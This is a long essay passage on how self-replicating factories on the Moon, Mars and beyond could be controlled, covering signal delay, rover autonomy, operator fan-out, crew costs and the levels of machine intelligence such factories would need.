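The display works only if the model is right. In 1993, German researchers on the ground used prediction to catch a floating object with a robot arm aboard the Space Shuttle, despite a delay of several seconds. A floating object is relatively easy to predict because it drifts in a straight line. A model of a robot arm can show the arm reaching a bolt, but not that the bolt has seized. Over 20 minutes, a Martian work site can also change in ways that nobody has modelled.

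Black's students sometimes jammed the gripper by pressing it into the table without noticing, and could go through several waits before they found out. A force limit avoids this by stopping the arm automatically when the resistance gets too high. Passing the force back to the operator's hand can make the arm unstable, because the operator feels a push from several seconds ago and responds to it too late. Black recommended a simple visual display of the force. He also wanted a brake on the operator's control handle, because even breathing could move it during a wait.

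Supervisory control reduces the number of corrections that have to come from Earth. If a robot on Mars is told to "insert the bearing" and handles 99 of the 100 corrections itself, its total wait for Earth falls from 33 hours to 20 minutes. The remaining correction will often be the hardest one to automate.

Supervisory control is attractive even on the Moon. Boeing's *Robotic Lunar Surface Operations* (1990), a study for NASA of how robots could set up a lunar base, ranks full autonomy first where possible, then supervision, then direct steering. In *Automation and Robotics Considerations for a Lunar Base*, Sliwa, Harrison and colleagues proposed that software do most of a task and an operator help at the difficult points, partly because a lunar base would have too many machines running at once for people to control each by hand.

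### Faults that develop faster than the delay

An operator on Earth can prevent damage only if the fault takes longer to develop than the signal's round trip plus the time the operator needs to notice it and decide what to do. A hauler moving at 5 kilometres per hour covers 3.6 metres in the 2.6 seconds a signal takes to reach the Moon and return, and 1.7 kilometres in 20 minutes. Even on the Moon, the hauler must be able to stop itself before it hits something, and a robot that is losing hold of a part must tighten its grip without waiting for a command.

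Better AI on Earth would not help with these faults, because a computer on Earth is as far from the factory as a human operator is. Shubov would run his lunar factory with tens of thousands of computers on Earth, but they could not react in time to catch a falling part. Software can avoid the delay only if it runs on a computer at the site.

Slow faults, such as a bearing that wears out over weeks, leave people on Earth enough time to respond even if the factory is on Ceres. Sliwa and colleagues recommend that computers on site monitor for both fast and slow faults and keep a damaged system running at a reduced level until someone can repair it. This helps remote operation because a fast fault that the machines can contain becomes a slow one, which people have time to diagnose. How much intelligence the machines need for this depends on how varied the faults are.

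### What rover operators have achieved

The Soviet Union showed in the 1970s that people can drive a vehicle on the Moon from Earth. Lunokhod 1 covered about 10.5 kilometres in ten months, and in 1973 Lunokhod 2 covered about 39 kilometres in four months. A crew of five on Earth operated each rover. The driver saw a series of still pictures, each of which could take about 3 to 20 seconds to arrive, so the slow data link often caused more delay than the signal's travel time. Lunokhod 2 failed after it brushed a crater wall and picked up dust, which made it overheat.

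NASA cannot steer its Mars rovers this way. Instead, human planners have studied images of the ground and set waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, as SciTechDaily's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Makes History With AI-Planned Drive* (2026) explains. The team typically sends one set of commands each Martian day, so the effective delay is about a day. A job that needs 100 corrections from Earth would take more than three months.

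Rovers get around this by doing more for themselves. Perseverance's AutoNav software picks a path around hazards between waypoints. The rover drove a marathon distance in less than half the 11 years Opportunity took (Brown, 2026, *Perseverance has driven a marathon across Mars in less than half the time Opportunity needed*). It has since broken the record for distance driven on another planet (CBS News, *Perseverance Mars rover sets new driving record on surface of another world*). Some of the difference in pace between the two rovers may come from their missions' scientific plans rather than from autonomy, since both stopped often to study rocks. Lunokhod 2, with people steering, covered nearly a marathon distance in four months.

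Perseverance also does some of its own scheduling, using an On Board Planner that makes decisions on the spot to waste less time and energy (Chien, Francis and Gaines, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, 2026). The software, which the rover received in late 2023, has raised its scientific productivity by more than 10 percent, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s productivity* (2026).

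A factory might gain more than Perseverance, which is a single vehicle, because a furnace that falls behind schedule can hold up every machine that needs its metal. But a factory is also harder to schedule, because so many of its machines depend on one another.

### The Mars drives planned by generative AI

In December 2025 NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) let Claude, a generative AI model made by Anthropic, plan two of Perseverance's drives. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) states that Claude created a safe route without input from human route planners. Claude analysed the same kinds of images and data that human planners use, then chose the waypoints.

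Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. Jalopnik's *Mars Rover Can't Escape AI Even On A Whole Separate Planet* reports that engineers first tested the commands on a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. On Mars, the rover's driving software departed slightly from the planned route because of what it found there.

Claude chose the route instead of people, while engineers still checked the plan and software on the rover handled the ground in front of the wheels. Claude planned the route on Earth, so it saved the planners work but did not reduce the signal delay. A signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, so a round trip takes about 40.

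The two drives suggest that AI on Earth could take over some of the routine planning for a distant factory, but they are too few to show how often such plans would fail without the engineers' checks. JPL's Matt Wallace, quoted by Jalopnik, hopes to put such systems on the rovers, where they could respond to surprises without waiting for instructions from Earth.

### Operators in orbit

People could also avoid most of the delay by operating the factory from a spacecraft orbiting the same planet. A satellite about 17,000 kilometres above the Martian equator circles at the same rate as Mars turns, so it stays above one site. A signal takes 0.11 seconds to travel from there to the site and back. Waiting for 100 corrections would then take 11 seconds instead of 33 hours.

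The European Space Agency (ESA) and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have rehearsed this arrangement with astronauts on the Space Station and robots on Earth. In 2017 and 2018, astronauts used a tablet to command Justin, a wheeled humanoid robot, in a mock-up near Munich of a Martian solar power plant. They chose tasks from a menu, and Justin computed the movements. In 2019, astronaut Luca Parmitano drove a rover in a Dutch hangar and picked up rocks with its arm, feeling the forces through a control handle despite a delay of about 0.8 seconds.

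These experiments covered both supervisory control and direct steering, though for hours at a time and with support staff next to the robots, while a factory would need such control for years. As the 0.8-second delay shows, relays and computers could add much more delay than distance does. Even so, 100 such delays add up to only 80 seconds.

A crew in orbit avoids the landing and the launch back from the surface, but it still needs air, food, radiation shielding and transport home, and it can't repair anything by hand. From a low orbit, the crew would see the factory for only a few minutes on each pass, unless it had relay satellites. Mercury turns so slowly that a spacecraft can't stay above one site, so a crew there would need relays whatever its orbit. Operators in orbit therefore make most sense for a short, difficult stage such as setting up the seed on Mars, when many jobs are unfamiliar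 and the software has had little practice.

### Which jobs can people do from Earth?

A job suits remote control from Earth if it can tolerate the delay in getting a reply from operators there. The table shows which of the main control jobs meet this test, assuming nobody is in orbit or on site.

| Job | Moon | Mercury, Mars and Ceres |
|---|---|---|
| Design and the decision to replicate | People on Earth | People on Earth |
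| Scheduling | People on Earth can adjust it through the day | People on Earth set goals, and software on site adjusts the timetable |
| Digging and hauling | People on Earth can steer | People on Earth choose destinations, and the machines drive |
| Fine assembly | People on Earth can guide the arms, slowly | Machines on site |
| Diagnosing faults | People on Earth, once the machine is safe | People on Earth for slow faults, software on site for the rest |
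| Repair | People on Earth can work through a robot's arms | Machines make routine repairs, and people on Earth plan unusual ones |
| Emergency stops and gripping reflexes | Machines on site | Machines on site |

Mars and Ceres share a column in the table because the longer delay at Ceres mainly adds to the time people wait and has less effect on what they can do. If an unusual repair takes five exchanges with Earth, the total wait is just under four hours for Mars and five and a half for Ceres, assuming the greatest distances and an unbroken link. Either wait is acceptable if the rest of the factory can keep working without the broken machine.

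## Can the number of human operators keep pace with the factory's growth?

If every machine needs the same amount of human attention, a factory that doubles in size each year also needs twice as many operators each year, and it will eventually run out of them. How soon that happens depends on how much more machinery each operator can look after as the factory grows.

Shubov expects little improvement. He writes that each time his factory doubles, the number of astronauts it needs rises "by a factor a little less than 2". If *f* is that factor and the factory starts with *S* people, then after *n* doublings it needs

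staff = S × f^n

and each person looks after (2/f)^n times as much machinery as at the start. The table is for a factory that starts with 100 people.

| Staff growth per doubling (*f*) | Staff after 10 doublings | Machinery per person after 10 doublings | Staff after 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102,400 | Unchanged | 105 million |
| 1.9 | 61,000 | 1.7 times | 38 million |
| 1.5 | 5,800 | 18 times | 333,000 |
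| 1 | 100 | 1,024 times | 100 |

A workforce on Earth could probably cope with ten doublings, or roughly thousandfold growth, even at a factor of 1.9, since many companies employ more than the 61,000 people required. Ten more doublings would take 38 million people, more than the labour force of most countries. Staffing is therefore a strong argument against human operators only if the factory has to grow by something closer to a millionfold.

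A factory that runs out of people can still grow, but only as fast as the amount of machinery each person runs. Suppose the factory can never have more than 10,000 staff. If staff grows by a factor of 1.9 with each doubling of the factory, it reaches that limit after about seven doublings, at 140 times its original size. At a factor of 1.5, it completes eleven doublings and reaches the limit at 2,600 times its original size.

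Shubov's population figures fit a factor of 1.9 per doubling only if the first crew is very small. He expects tens of thousands of astronauts after 10 to 12 doublings. If that means 30,000, the first crew had between 14 and 49 people. If it had 1,000, the factor would be about 1.3 or 1.4. A crew of a few dozen is also hard to reconcile with the tens of thousands of computers on Earth that he wants for his lunar factory, unless software does most of the work on them.

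### Fan-out

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use "fan-out" to mean the number of robots one person can operate at once. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, estimate fan-out from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working well again.

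fan-out = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

The ratio is the number of other robots that the operator can attend to while the first one works alone.

If a hauler's typical fault takes ten minutes of an operator's time, one operator can look after 7 haulers that each have a fault every hour, 49 that have one every eight hours, or about 1,000 that have one a week. To keep the staff constant while the factory doubles ten times, each operator would have to look after 1,024 times as many haulers. Haulers that at first needed help every hour would then have to run for about 50 days without it.

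These figures are for operators on duty. Filling one post around the clock takes about four people, each working 40 hours a week.

Signal delay affects fan-out differently on the Moon and on Mars. The lunar delay is too short for the operator to do other work while waiting, so it adds to the interaction time. If waiting lengthens a ten-minute job to just over 14 minutes, as with the bearing, fan-out falls from 49 to about 34.

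An operator on Earth who is repairing a machine on Mars can work on other machines while waiting for signals. Suppose a repair takes five exchanges, each with two minutes of attention and a 20-minute signal round trip. The operator spends only ten minutes on it, although the delay leaves the machine idle for 100 minutes. But people lose track when they switch between jobs. If the operator needs another two minutes at each exchange to remember what was going on, the repair takes 20 minutes of attention, and one person can keep only half as many machines running.

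### What operators have managed in experiments

Measured fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once, is usually small. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites simulations in which one person controlled 1 to 12 unmanned aircraft, or 1 to 8 ground vehicles.

Crandall and his co-workers had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes while also doing arithmetic or managing a second robot. Robots under joystick control needed nearly constant attention. When the students gave a robot a list of waypoints instead, it still worked at about 40 percent of capacity after 30 seconds without attention. Robots needed attention more often in mazes with more clutter and junctions. In a further test with a real robot in a condemned building, errors in the robot's estimate of its position sometimes caused it to misplace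 the waypoints.

Better software doesn't always raise fan-out by much. *Plan or not* (2014) reports that, in a search-and-rescue task, fan-out was 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for robots that could not.

*Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) describes work closer to a factory's. One person supervised four robots at once as they moved objects in cluttered scenes, guiding them only when they needed help. If every scene took the full five minutes allowed, 20 scenes would take 25 minutes of the person's time instead of 100. The robots succeeded slightly less often than when the person guided them one at a time.

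The fan-out formula is also too optimistic, because it assumes that the operator notices every problem at once and is free to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell add the time that vehicles spend waiting for attention:

fan-out = 1 + neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time)

In their simulation, one person supervised four highly automated aircraft. Counting the time that aircraft spent waiting for the operator lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent, mostly because operators failed to notice that an aircraft needed them. The reduction was still 36 percent when the automation acted by itself unless the operator stepped in. If the same reductions applied to the operator with 49 haulers, that person could realistically supervise between 16 and 31. They also cite evidence that people perform much worse when they are busy more than 70 percent of the time, so a factory needs some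 slack in its staffing.

More recently, *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson et al., 2025) found that the two most common models both overestimate fan-out. The paper distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. The larger the difference, the more of the robot's ability is wasted. For example, an operator who checks a hauler every ten minutes gains nothing from its ability to run unattended all day.

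One way to get past these limits is to command many machines at once. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood saw little benefit from giving one person more than about eight robots in a search task, but that some tasks with large swarms of simple robots have no such plateau. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that an operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots if each needs its own command, but much more slowly if one command goes to many.

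*Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) applies a version of this idea to construction. Pairs of operators directed eight robots and could set a goal for the whole group or steer individual robots. An earlier study by the same team found that having both options improved a single operator's performance. A factory's operators could use group commands for digging or laying out solar panels. Such commands are much less useful for handling faults, which usually affect one machine at a time and differ from case to case.

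Fan-out models also tend to assume that the robots are independent, whereas machines in a factory depend on one another. A hauler that waits 20 minutes for an operator delays only its own load if there are plenty of other haulers, but a furnace that waits 20 minutes can stop the casting hall. Stocks of ore and parts between the stages reduce this problem but add mass.

### Robotaxis

Driverless taxis provide more recent evidence than the laboratory experiments, and companies run them commercially in large numbers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. The assistants answer requests for information that a car's software sends in ambiguous situations, and the software can reject their advice. They do not watch or steer the cars.

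If all 3,000 cars were on the road and every assistant was constantly busy, each car would get an average of 1.4 minutes of help per hour. The true average is probably lower, but outsiders cannot calculate it. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often people intervene, and all seven refused to tell him, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

A count of the cars' remote operators also leaves out much of the labour. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reports that about 70 workers staff each of Waymo's depots, where they park, charge, clean and fix the cars. Even with only one depot in each of the 14 cities where Waymo operates, that would be nearly 1,000 workers for about 3,800 cars, or roughly one for every four. In a space factory with nobody on site, robots would have to do these jobs, and they would need their own operators or software.

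For a growing factory, the trend in the ratio of operators to machines matters more than the ratio at any one time. In China, according to Human Progress, regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars. The robotaxi company Pony.ai reported one for every 20 in early 2025 and aimed for one for every 30 by the end of that year. If its fleet had doubled while it moved from the first ratio to the second, its remote staff would have grown by only a third.

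In KrASIA's *Pony.ai CEO James Peng on the company's path in autonomous driving*, Peng makes the weaker claim that the company will not need significantly more staff per vehicle as its fleet expands. That suits a taxi company, whose income grows with its fleet, but a self-replicating factory with a constant number of staff per machine would need twice as many staff each time it doubled.

Averages also don't account for emergencies that affect many machines at once. When hail hit Beijing in September 2025, Pony.ai's cars pulled over by themselves. KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* describes how one remote assistant then spent several hours checking that the cars had stopped safely and calling the passengers. A factory made of copies is especially prone to such emergencies because its machines share designs, software and batches of metal. If a batch of bearings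 starts to fail in 500 haulers in the same week, an operator who normally looks after 49 of them will fall far behind.

### Answering each question once

Copying also has an advantage, because a solution that works for one copy may work for all of them. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* proposes a metal shed about a metre across, full of robot arms and machine tools, that builds copies of itself from steel and imported parts. AI in a distant data centre runs the shed and asks people for help with problems it cannot handle. The essay points out that the human help available to each shed has to fall exponentially as the sheds multiply. It proposes sharing every answer with all the sheds, so that people need to solve each problem only once. It leaves open how to update the AI while the sheds are working.

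The essay imagines a billion sheds on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. If each needed ten minutes of human help a year, providing it would take about 83,000 people working full time. If the sheds shared every answer they received, the number of people needed would depend on how many new problems arose, and a billion sheds could need hardly more staff than a million sheds would.

This is the best reason to expect a factor well below Shubov's, but it applies only to problems that advice can solve. A burnt-out motor still needs a replacement and a robot to fit it, however many times the same failure has occurred before. A growing factory also keeps producing new problems as it digs into different soil, adopts new designs and wears out its older machines.

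### People on site

Crews at the factory can react without delay and fix things by hand, but someone has to transport, house and feed them. Covering one post around the clock takes about four people, and on Mercury, unlike on Earth, they all need life support even when off duty.

Most of this burden falls on the factory, because its furnaces and workshops have to make living quarters as well as machines. Suppose that the crew grows in proportion to the machinery, and that every ton of machinery needs *k* tons of housing and life support. The factory then has to make 1 + *k* tons for each ton of new machinery, so

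doubling time with a crew = (1 + k) × doubling time without one

Shubov's figures allow a rough estimate of *k*. After 10 to 12 doublings, his colony has several million tons of structure and machinery for tens of thousands of astronauts. If there are 3 million tons and 30,000 people, that is about 100 tons each. He puts the mass of a luxury cruise ship at about 85 tons per cabin. If the astronauts lived at that standard, two to a cabin, each person's quarters would take up about 43 of the 100 tons, making *k* about 0.74. A factory that could double in one year without a crew would take 21 months with one, and ten years of growth would multiply it by 54 instead of 1,024. Smaller quarters or the use of raw soil for radiation shielding would reduce this slowdown.

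Transporting the operators adds to the cost. If a starting crew of 100 grows by a factor of 1.9 each time the factory doubles, the tenth doubling requires 29,000 new people. Fewer than 1,000 people have been to space. Using 2020 prices, Shubov estimates that chemical rockets cost about $15,400 per kilogram delivered on a journey needing a velocity change of 10 kilometres per second. If each passenger and their supplies weigh one ton, moving 29,000 people costs about $450 billion, close to Shubov's likely minimum of $500 billion for colonising the whole solar system. He plans to use electric thrusters, which need far less fuel. By his figures, they would cut the cost to about $50 billion, not counting the ships and their power plants.

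Shubov wants hydroponic farms to feed the crew. These would reduce deliveries but also need machinery and workers, so some of the new staff would be looking after other staff. A factory on the Moon would avoid nearly all of this because the Moon is close enough for operators to stay on Earth.

### Does the growth have to continue?

Growth may stop before staffing becomes a problem. The NASA team's layout that ends after three generations has 40 factories. If each needed 100 people and nobody became more productive, they would need 4,000 people in total. A customer who wants a fixed number of solar power satellites can stop the growth there and use the factories to build them.

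Most of the work may also be routine. Suppose a factory has 900 fixed machines that each need ten minutes of attention a month, and 100 mobile robots that each need ten minutes an hour. The fixed machines occupy only about a fifth of one operator, and the robots occupy 17. Routine machinery keeps the starting staff low, but this only postpones the limit. If staff double with the factory, starting with a tenth as many people allows a little over three more doublings before the factory reaches the limit. For a permanent solution, the work that isn't routine has to become a smaller share of the total as the factory grows, or the machines have to get better at it.

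Shubov's aim is settlement, so he would see a growing crew as a benefit as well as a burden. He would consider a factory that filled Mercury with unattended machinery to have failed at its purpose.

But finding enough people would still be difficult. Shubov expects the population to rise from tens of thousands to a billion in 15 to 18 doublings. If each doubling took a year, space would have to gain more than 400 million people in the last year, over three times the number of babies born on Earth annually. Either the doublings become much slower as the colony grows, or the machinery grows much faster than the population and has to run with fewer people per machine.

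### A chain of command

The NASA team of 1980 considered how to control self-replicating probes that spread from star to star, an extreme case of exponential growth in the number of machines. It called the problem of keeping track of them "staggering". Part of its answer was a chain of command in which each probe communicates directly only with its parent and its offspring, passing orders down and reports up. For rare and critical events, a probe can broadcast an alarm to the whole network and to Earth.

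The same chain would suit a family of factories. If each factory builds three copies, it never has more than four neighbours in the chain, and Earth needs to communicate only with the first factory. This solves the communication problem, but it reduces the number of operators only if the factories resolve problems themselves instead of forwarding them.

Suppose that each factory produces the same number of problems it can't solve, and that every factory above it in the chain passes on a fraction *q* of what it receives. There are 3^g factories in generation *g*, and each of their messages goes through *g* ancestors, so the amount that reaches Earth from that generation is

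(3q)^g

times what the first factory sends. If each ancestor settles 90 percent of the problems, *q* is 0.1, and the total for all generations stays below 1.43 times the first factory's own problems, however large the family becomes. If each settles only half, every generation sends Earth 1.5 times as much as the one before. With three copies per factory, the workload on Earth stays bounded only if *q* is below one third.

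A parent factory probably could not settle so much, since it is nearly the same machine as its offspring. If the offspring's software cannot solve a problem, the parent's probably cannot either, unless the parent has met the problem before or has better computers. The chain is also vulnerable to breakdowns in old factories, because a broken factory's descendants lose contact with Earth unless they have another route.

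### AI on Earth or AI at the factory

AI running in a data centre on Earth could relieve the shortage of operators, because copying software is much easier than training another person. However, it would not remove the signal delay.

| Who directs the machines | Does the supply of people limit growth? | Does the signal delay remain? |
|---|---|---|
| People on Earth | Yes | Yes |
| AI on Earth | No, but computing power has to grow | Yes |
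| People on site | Yes, and they need housing | No |
| AI on site | No, but it needs more chips at the factory | No |

On the Moon, AI on Earth may be able to control everything except fast reactions such as emergency stops. It has an advantage over AI on site because the most powerful chips can stay in data centres on Earth, and the factory needs only simpler ones to run its motors and radios. For Mars, the same AI could plan the work of thousands of robots without extra operators, but software on site would have to control each robot's movements.

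AI on Earth also needs enough data to monitor the factories. A thousand factories send a thousand times as much video as one, so with factories on Mars, radio bandwidth may run out before computing power does.

Even with AI as the operator, people may want to check its work, as NASA's engineers did before Perseverance drove the routes Claude planned. If people have to approve every plan, the number of approvers will double each time the factory does, just as the number of operators would have. A fixed number of people can keep pace only by checking a shrinking share of the plans, such as a random sample and the ones the software marks as unusual.

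## How much machine intelligence does the factory need?

Replication by itself needs no intelligence. The bacterium *E. coli* can copy itself in about 20 minutes by fixed chemistry, without a brain. If a self-replicating factory needs AI, it must be for something the bacterium doesn't have to do.

Von Neumann's constructor, a machine that builds others from a description stored on a tape, supports the same argument. *Self Replicating Machines on the Moon* matches the constructor's parts to those of a living cell. The part that builds corresponds to ribosomes, which make proteins, and the part that copies the tape corresponds to polymerases, which copy DNA and RNA.

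Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, write the process in two lines. I stands for the instructions, A for a machine that copies them, B for a machine that builds what they describe, and the arrow means "creates":

I + A → I

I + B → A + B

After both steps there are two sets of instructions and two sets of machines. Replication needs A and B but not a machine C that designs things. C would need a different line, C → I, because it writes instructions instead of following them.

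Freitas notes that von Neumann also wanted his machine to work as a general-purpose computer. That requires far less than general intelligence, since even the chip in a washing machine comes close to being a general-purpose computer. Self-copying turned out not to require even this ability. In 1984 the computer scientist Christopher Langton designed a pattern of 86 squares that copies itself on a checkerboard like von Neumann's and can do almost nothing else.

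But all these machines receive a great deal ready-made. Even a universal constructor, as Ellery defines it, needs suitable raw materials and energy in the right form. A lunar factory has to make those materials from whatever its diggers bring in.

### What the bacterium gets for free

A bacterium's parts largely assemble themselves. Proteins fold into shape, and molecules drift until they meet the ones they fit. But a gear in a warehouse stays there until a machine picks it up, turns it the right way round and pushes it onto a shaft.

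The genome of *E. coli* contains about 9 million bits, while the NASA team's upper estimate for its lunar factory's instructions was a trillion, about 100,000 times as many. Much of the difference is probably because the factory's program has to describe movements that happen in a cell through chemistry alone.

The bacterium's food is also more uniform than ore. Every molecule of glucose is the same, but two loads of lunar soil can differ in grain size, mineral content and the number of rocks that will jam a crusher. And the bacterium's design comes from billions of years of selection, in which countless cells died. Some cells still die when they land in the wrong place, while others survive elsewhere. The owner of a single 100-ton seed can't accept losses on that scale.

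*Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) describes a self-replicating system made up of a factory and a group of specialised robots, and says that running them would take far better AI than existed at the time. It attributes the habit of picturing a self-replicating machine as a bacterium, a single device that wanders about and copies itself "almost magically", to an unconscious "biological bias".

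None of this proves that the factory needs AI, because engineers can make its surroundings more uniform. Hein and Baxter point out that some processes tolerate a wide range of inputs. Sintering, which heats soil until the grains stick together, works on many kinds of soil, whereas each pure metal or alloy needs its own specialised process. But the tolerant processes may produce weaker parts.

Weak parts slow replication. Metzger and colleagues assume in their growth model that early machines made from poor lunar alloys weigh 2.5 times as much as the imported originals, so the same printers take about 2.5 times as long to make them. A designer can therefore reduce the machine intelligence the factory needs by accepting a longer doubling time, at least for jobs where cruder materials will do.

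### Fixed programs, trained models and open-ended problems

*It's time for a self-reproducing machine* describes a self-copying metal shed in which little of the work may need AI. Ordinary calculator software does the arithmetic. Project-planning software keeps a list of thousands of tasks, so the AI only has to choose the next one, carry it out, and add a new task if something goes wrong. A third program, of a kind machine shops already use, turns drawings of parts into cutting movements and drives the motors.

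The AI clamps the metal in place, notices when a cut goes wrong and changes the plan. It would learn from books on metalworking, videos of machinists explaining their work, and recordings of people thinking aloud as they operate the shed remotely.

Readers of the essay disagreed about even this division. One doubted that much AI was necessary, since a 3D printer follows a long list of preprogrammed steps with hardly any feedback. Another thought the necessary AI was missing, because no AI in use could direct a robot arm through a machinist's everyday jobs, such as changing cutting inserts and pulling out tangles of metal shavings. This reader's former employer had tried for over a decade to automate its production completely. Its robotic cells machined, cleaned and measured parts, and often ran for six hours or more without intervention, but some still needed frequent attention.

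The same division applies to a space factory's control jobs. In this table, "trained model" means software that has learned one kind of task from examples.

| Job | Fixed program | Trained model | Open-ended problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Reuse stored drawings | Adjust a recipe to the measured ore | Redesign a part around a missing material |
| Scheduling | Compute and update the timetable | Predict how long each job will take | Decide what to give up when a key furnace is lost |
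| Moving machines | Repeat a motion with parts in fixed places | Drive over rough ground, or grasp parts lying at odd angles | Handle objects unlike any in its training |
| Diagnosing faults | Stop when a reading passes a limit | Recognise a familiar fault from its vibration | Trace a fault with no precedent or several causes |
| Repair | Swap a module designed for swapping | Clear a common type of jam | Improvise with the materials on hand |
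| Deciding to replicate | Count the copies and stop | Forecast whether stocks will last | Judge whether another factory is worth having |

The open-ended problems may account for only a small share of the work, but they are hard to remove. Suppose a factory has 100 stoppages a day. Ten common faults cause 90 of them, and a thousand rare faults cause the other 10. Engineers can write or train a response to each common fault. Each rare fault occurs only about once every 100 days, so a robot cannot learn much about it from its own experience. If 100 factories pooled their records, each rare fault would appear about once a day. As the number of factories grows, a trained model can therefore handle some problems that were once open-ended, provided that the factories remain similar enough for one factory's records to be useful in another.

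### From insects to humans

Metzger and colleagues rank robots by comparing them with animals, using a scale from the roboticist Hans Moravec. They assign a level to each generation of their lunar industry.

| Level | Ability | Generation | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect | Gives preprogrammed responses to its sensors | 1 | Already common |
| Lizard | Recognises what objects are for and uses this to guide its movements | 2 to 3 | 2020 |
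| Mouse | Improves at a task through positive and negative feedback | 4 to 5 | 2030 |
| Monkey | Keeps a mental model of the world, including what others intend | 6 | 2040 |
| Human | Reasons abstractly and decides what to do about the unexpected | Later | 2050 |

They write that the Moon needs only mouse-level intelligence by the end of the build-up, although their own table lists monkey-like robots for the sixth generation, the last they model. Robots for the asteroid belt may be monkey-like or better. Human-like robots are for places much further out, such as Pluto, where a robotic crew building a laboratory would be many hours from help.

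In Universe Today's *Building A Space Base, Part 3*, Metzger wanted a mouse-like robot that could, for example, pick up a nut and screw it onto a bolt without a person on Earth commanding every motion. He expected robotics on Earth to develop this ability anyway, and worried more about how to build robots in space without a long supply chain. Someone has to invent a motor so simple that robots containing it can assemble more of them.

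Mouse-level intelligence is a sensible target for the Moon because people on Earth can handle whatever the robots can't learn. It is a less convincing target for the asteroid belt. A robot that learns from feedback has to fail first, and some failures, such as letting a furnace full of metal solidify, can stop production for weeks.

The scale also assumes that machines will gain abilities in the order in which evolution produced them. But Moravec himself noticed in the 1980s that computers can match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they can match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. AI has since followed this pattern, with software that can write an essay on furnace design arriving before robots that can reliably do a maintenance worker's job. A factory might therefore have human-like help with diagnosis and redesign while its robots' physical skills are still somewhere between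 the lizard and mouse levels.

### Explorers and Philosophers

Hein and Baxter sort spacecraft for other stars by what their AI has to do. Their "Explorer" carries out a mission that people defined in advance and makes spare parts from stored designs. Their "Philosopher" sets its own goals, forms and tests hypotheses, and designs new equipment from what it finds. A "Founder" goes further and builds on a large scale, up to a habitat ready for people. (A fourth type, the "Ambassador", talks to aliens.)

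The NASA study made a similar distinction in 1980. *Technology Assessment of Advanced Automation for Space Missions* describes a satellite that compares its observations of Earth with a stored model, and a probe to Saturn's moon Titan that has to build a model from what it observes. The study ranked learning and hypothesis formation among the most urgent technologies for its missions.

To compare their probes, Hein and Baxter use a measure called pragmatic general intelligence:

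Π = Σ ν × γ × V

V is the machine's expected success at a particular goal in a particular environment. The formula weights each V by how likely the environment is (ν) and how likely the goal is in that environment (γ), then adds up the results.

Suppose the only goal is to make good iron, and the software succeeds 98 percent of the time with familiar soil, 70 percent with slightly unusual soil and never with strange soil. At a site where 90 percent of the soil is familiar, 8 percent slightly unusual and 2 percent strange, it succeeds 94 percent of the time overall. If those shares are 20, 30 and 50 percent, the same software succeeds only 41 percent of the time. The factory therefore needs a more intelligent controller when the soil in its new pits is less like the soil its programmers knew.

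Hein and Baxter claim that an Explorer's score falls towards zero as its surroundings stop resembling its training data. They assume this rather than derive it, and they had the pattern-recognition software of 2018 in mind. Models trained on much broader data often get worse gradually in unfamiliar surroundings.

The suggested design for the Philosopher is a Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the new version will do better. It would be little help with a jammed conveyor, because a proof about the factory needs an accurate mathematical description of it, and an engineer who had that description would already know what was wrong.

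A space factory doesn't fit neatly into either the Explorer or the Philosopher type. If it keeps building the same design from similar soil, it is close to an Explorer with a large workshop. Hein and Baxter discuss self-replicating probes under the Philosopher, because a probe at another star has to adapt its design to the resources there. Yet their table of abilities lists finding resources, designing, processing materials and construction only under the Founder. A lunar factory needs those practical skills more than the ability to do original science, and people on Earth can still do much of the design work.

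They conclude that most of their missions don't require artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of mental tasks. They argue that narrow software would be enough for specific tasks, and that general abilities become necessary when a task requires them, as with the Founder. This is nearly circular, since the dispute is about which tasks require them. Their better argument is that complex systems behave in unexpected ways, and resolving the resulting problems takes improvisation.

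Hein took a stronger position two years later in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020). He and Borgue judged that the AI of the day could not manage large-scale replication, with its separate mines and factories, and that something like AGI would have to come first. They said the same of autonomous navigation and landing. But in February 2021 Perseverance landed itself on Mars using software written for that single purpose, which compared camera images with a stored map and steered towards safe ground. This is a reason to be wary of their claim about factories too.

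### Factories, robots and software agents so far

Factories on Earth can already run for long periods with nobody on the floor if the work is regular enough. Fanuc, a Japanese company that uses robots to make robots, has reported running production unattended for up to 30 days. But its buildings receive finished components, clean power and metal of a known grade, and engineers and maintenance workers can be called in. Fanuc's experience shows that fixed automation can do a lot in a controlled hall, but it is little evidence that the same automation could run a mine.

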